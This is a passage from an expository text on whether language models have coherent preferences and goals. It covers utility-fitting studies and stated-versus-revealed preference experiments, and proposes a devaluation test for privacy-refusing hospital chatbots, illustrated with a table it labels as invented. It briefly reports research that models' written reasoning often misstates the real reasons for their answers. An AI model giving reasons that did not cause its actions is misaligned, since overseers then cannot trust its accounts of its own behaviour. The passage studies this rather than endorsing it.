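Mantas Mazeika and colleagues (2025) tested whether the choices of language models are consistent enough for us to summarise them with utilities. They described two outcomes, asked a model which it preferred, and repeated this for many pairs. Because a model may answer the same question differently on different occasions, they used a statistical model in which each outcome has an average utility, μ, and some random variation around it, with variance σ². The probability that a model chooses A over B is then

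P(A over B) = Φ( (μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²) )

where Φ converts a difference into a probability using the normal curve.

Suppose every outcome's utility has a variance of 0.5, so the square root of the sum of any two variances is 1. A model chooses A over B 80% of the time, and B over C 80% of the time. Each result implies a difference in average utility of about 0.84, so A should be about 1.68 better than C, and the model should choose A over C about 95% of the time. If it does, one set of utilities fits all three results. If it chooses A over C only half the time, these utilities don't fit.

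Mazeika and colleagues found that utilities fitted the choices of more capable models better than those of less capable ones. This is evidence against the idea that more capable models pick their answers at random or only copy unconnected scraps of text, but it is much weaker evidence about whether they have goals. The models' answers had no consequences, so a model could be coherent by consistently predicting what a certain kind of person would say. Coherent answers to one style of question may also change when the style changes, which is the problem Shanahan raised.

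### Do they do what they say?

Tagliabue and Dung (2025) compared what models said they preferred with what they did when moving around a virtual environment and choosing conversation topics. They also varied the penalties and rewards for different choices. The models' statements and behaviour agreed to a notable degree, though more closely in some models and conditions than in others. However, the models' answers to a wellbeing questionnaire changed when the prompts had different wording but the same meaning.

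The agreement is evidence that the stated preferences were not just words. If a model says it likes one topic best and then gives something up to reach it, it has at least two of the dispositions we expect of someone with that preference. A critic could say that the model is consistently playing a character, but if it did this in every situation, whatever it had to give up, we would face the full-profile question again. The unstable questionnaire answers are a more immediate reason for caution, because they suggest that some of the models' reports about themselves do not describe anything lasting.

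We can't find out why a chatbot refused something just by asking it. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, but Chalmers cites work by Turpin and colleagues (2023) which suggests that this reasoning often misstates the reasons for the answer. A clerk might refuse a request because he dislikes the caller's voice, but cite privacy. A chatbot may likewise give a reason that would justify its refusal but didn't cause it.

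Goldstein and Levinstein note that we have much less behavioural evidence about language models than about people, but perfect access to what happens inside them. They therefore expect representationalists to find it easier than interpretationists to settle whether models have beliefs and desires. To get evidence like that from the Othello experiment, researchers would have to find a state that seems to encode the goal of privacy, change it, and see what the chatbot does. If the chatbot only talked less about privacy, the state might just represent a topic. The state would look much more like a desire if the chatbot stopped closing files, warning staff and refusing strangers.

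### A devaluation test for chatbots

The experiment in which rats kept pressing a lever for food they no longer wanted could be adapted for chatbots. A hospital could tell a chatbot, as it told the three assistants, that a fault now sends the record to anyone the chatbot refuses, and see whether the chatbot stops refusing. But the notice also changes the prompt, and chatbots may respond to such changes for no good reason. The hospital therefore needs a control, such as a notice of the same length about a fault that makes refusals arrive a minute late. The table gives invented results for two chatbots, each receiving 100 requests from strangers in each condition.

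| Notice | Refusals by chatbot A | Refusals by chatbot B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97 | 97 |
| Refusals expose the record | 8 | 45 |
| Refusals arrive a minute late | 96 | 48 |

B refused less than half as often when refusing exposed records, but the control, an irrelevant notice, had almost the same effect. So B doesn't seem to have been trying to protect records, even partly. It seems to have only a tendency to refuse that almost any change can disturb, which is what someone who calls its dispositions shallow should predict. A is just as sensitive to its prompt, but it responds only to the change that matters for privacy. A conscientious clerk would also behave differently after hearing about the leak, and nobody would call her commitment shallow for that.

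A's results still don't show that it wants privacy for its own sake, since it may only want approval. To find out, the hospital would also have to change what the raters prefer, as with the three assistants, and compare the effect with that of another irrelevant notice.
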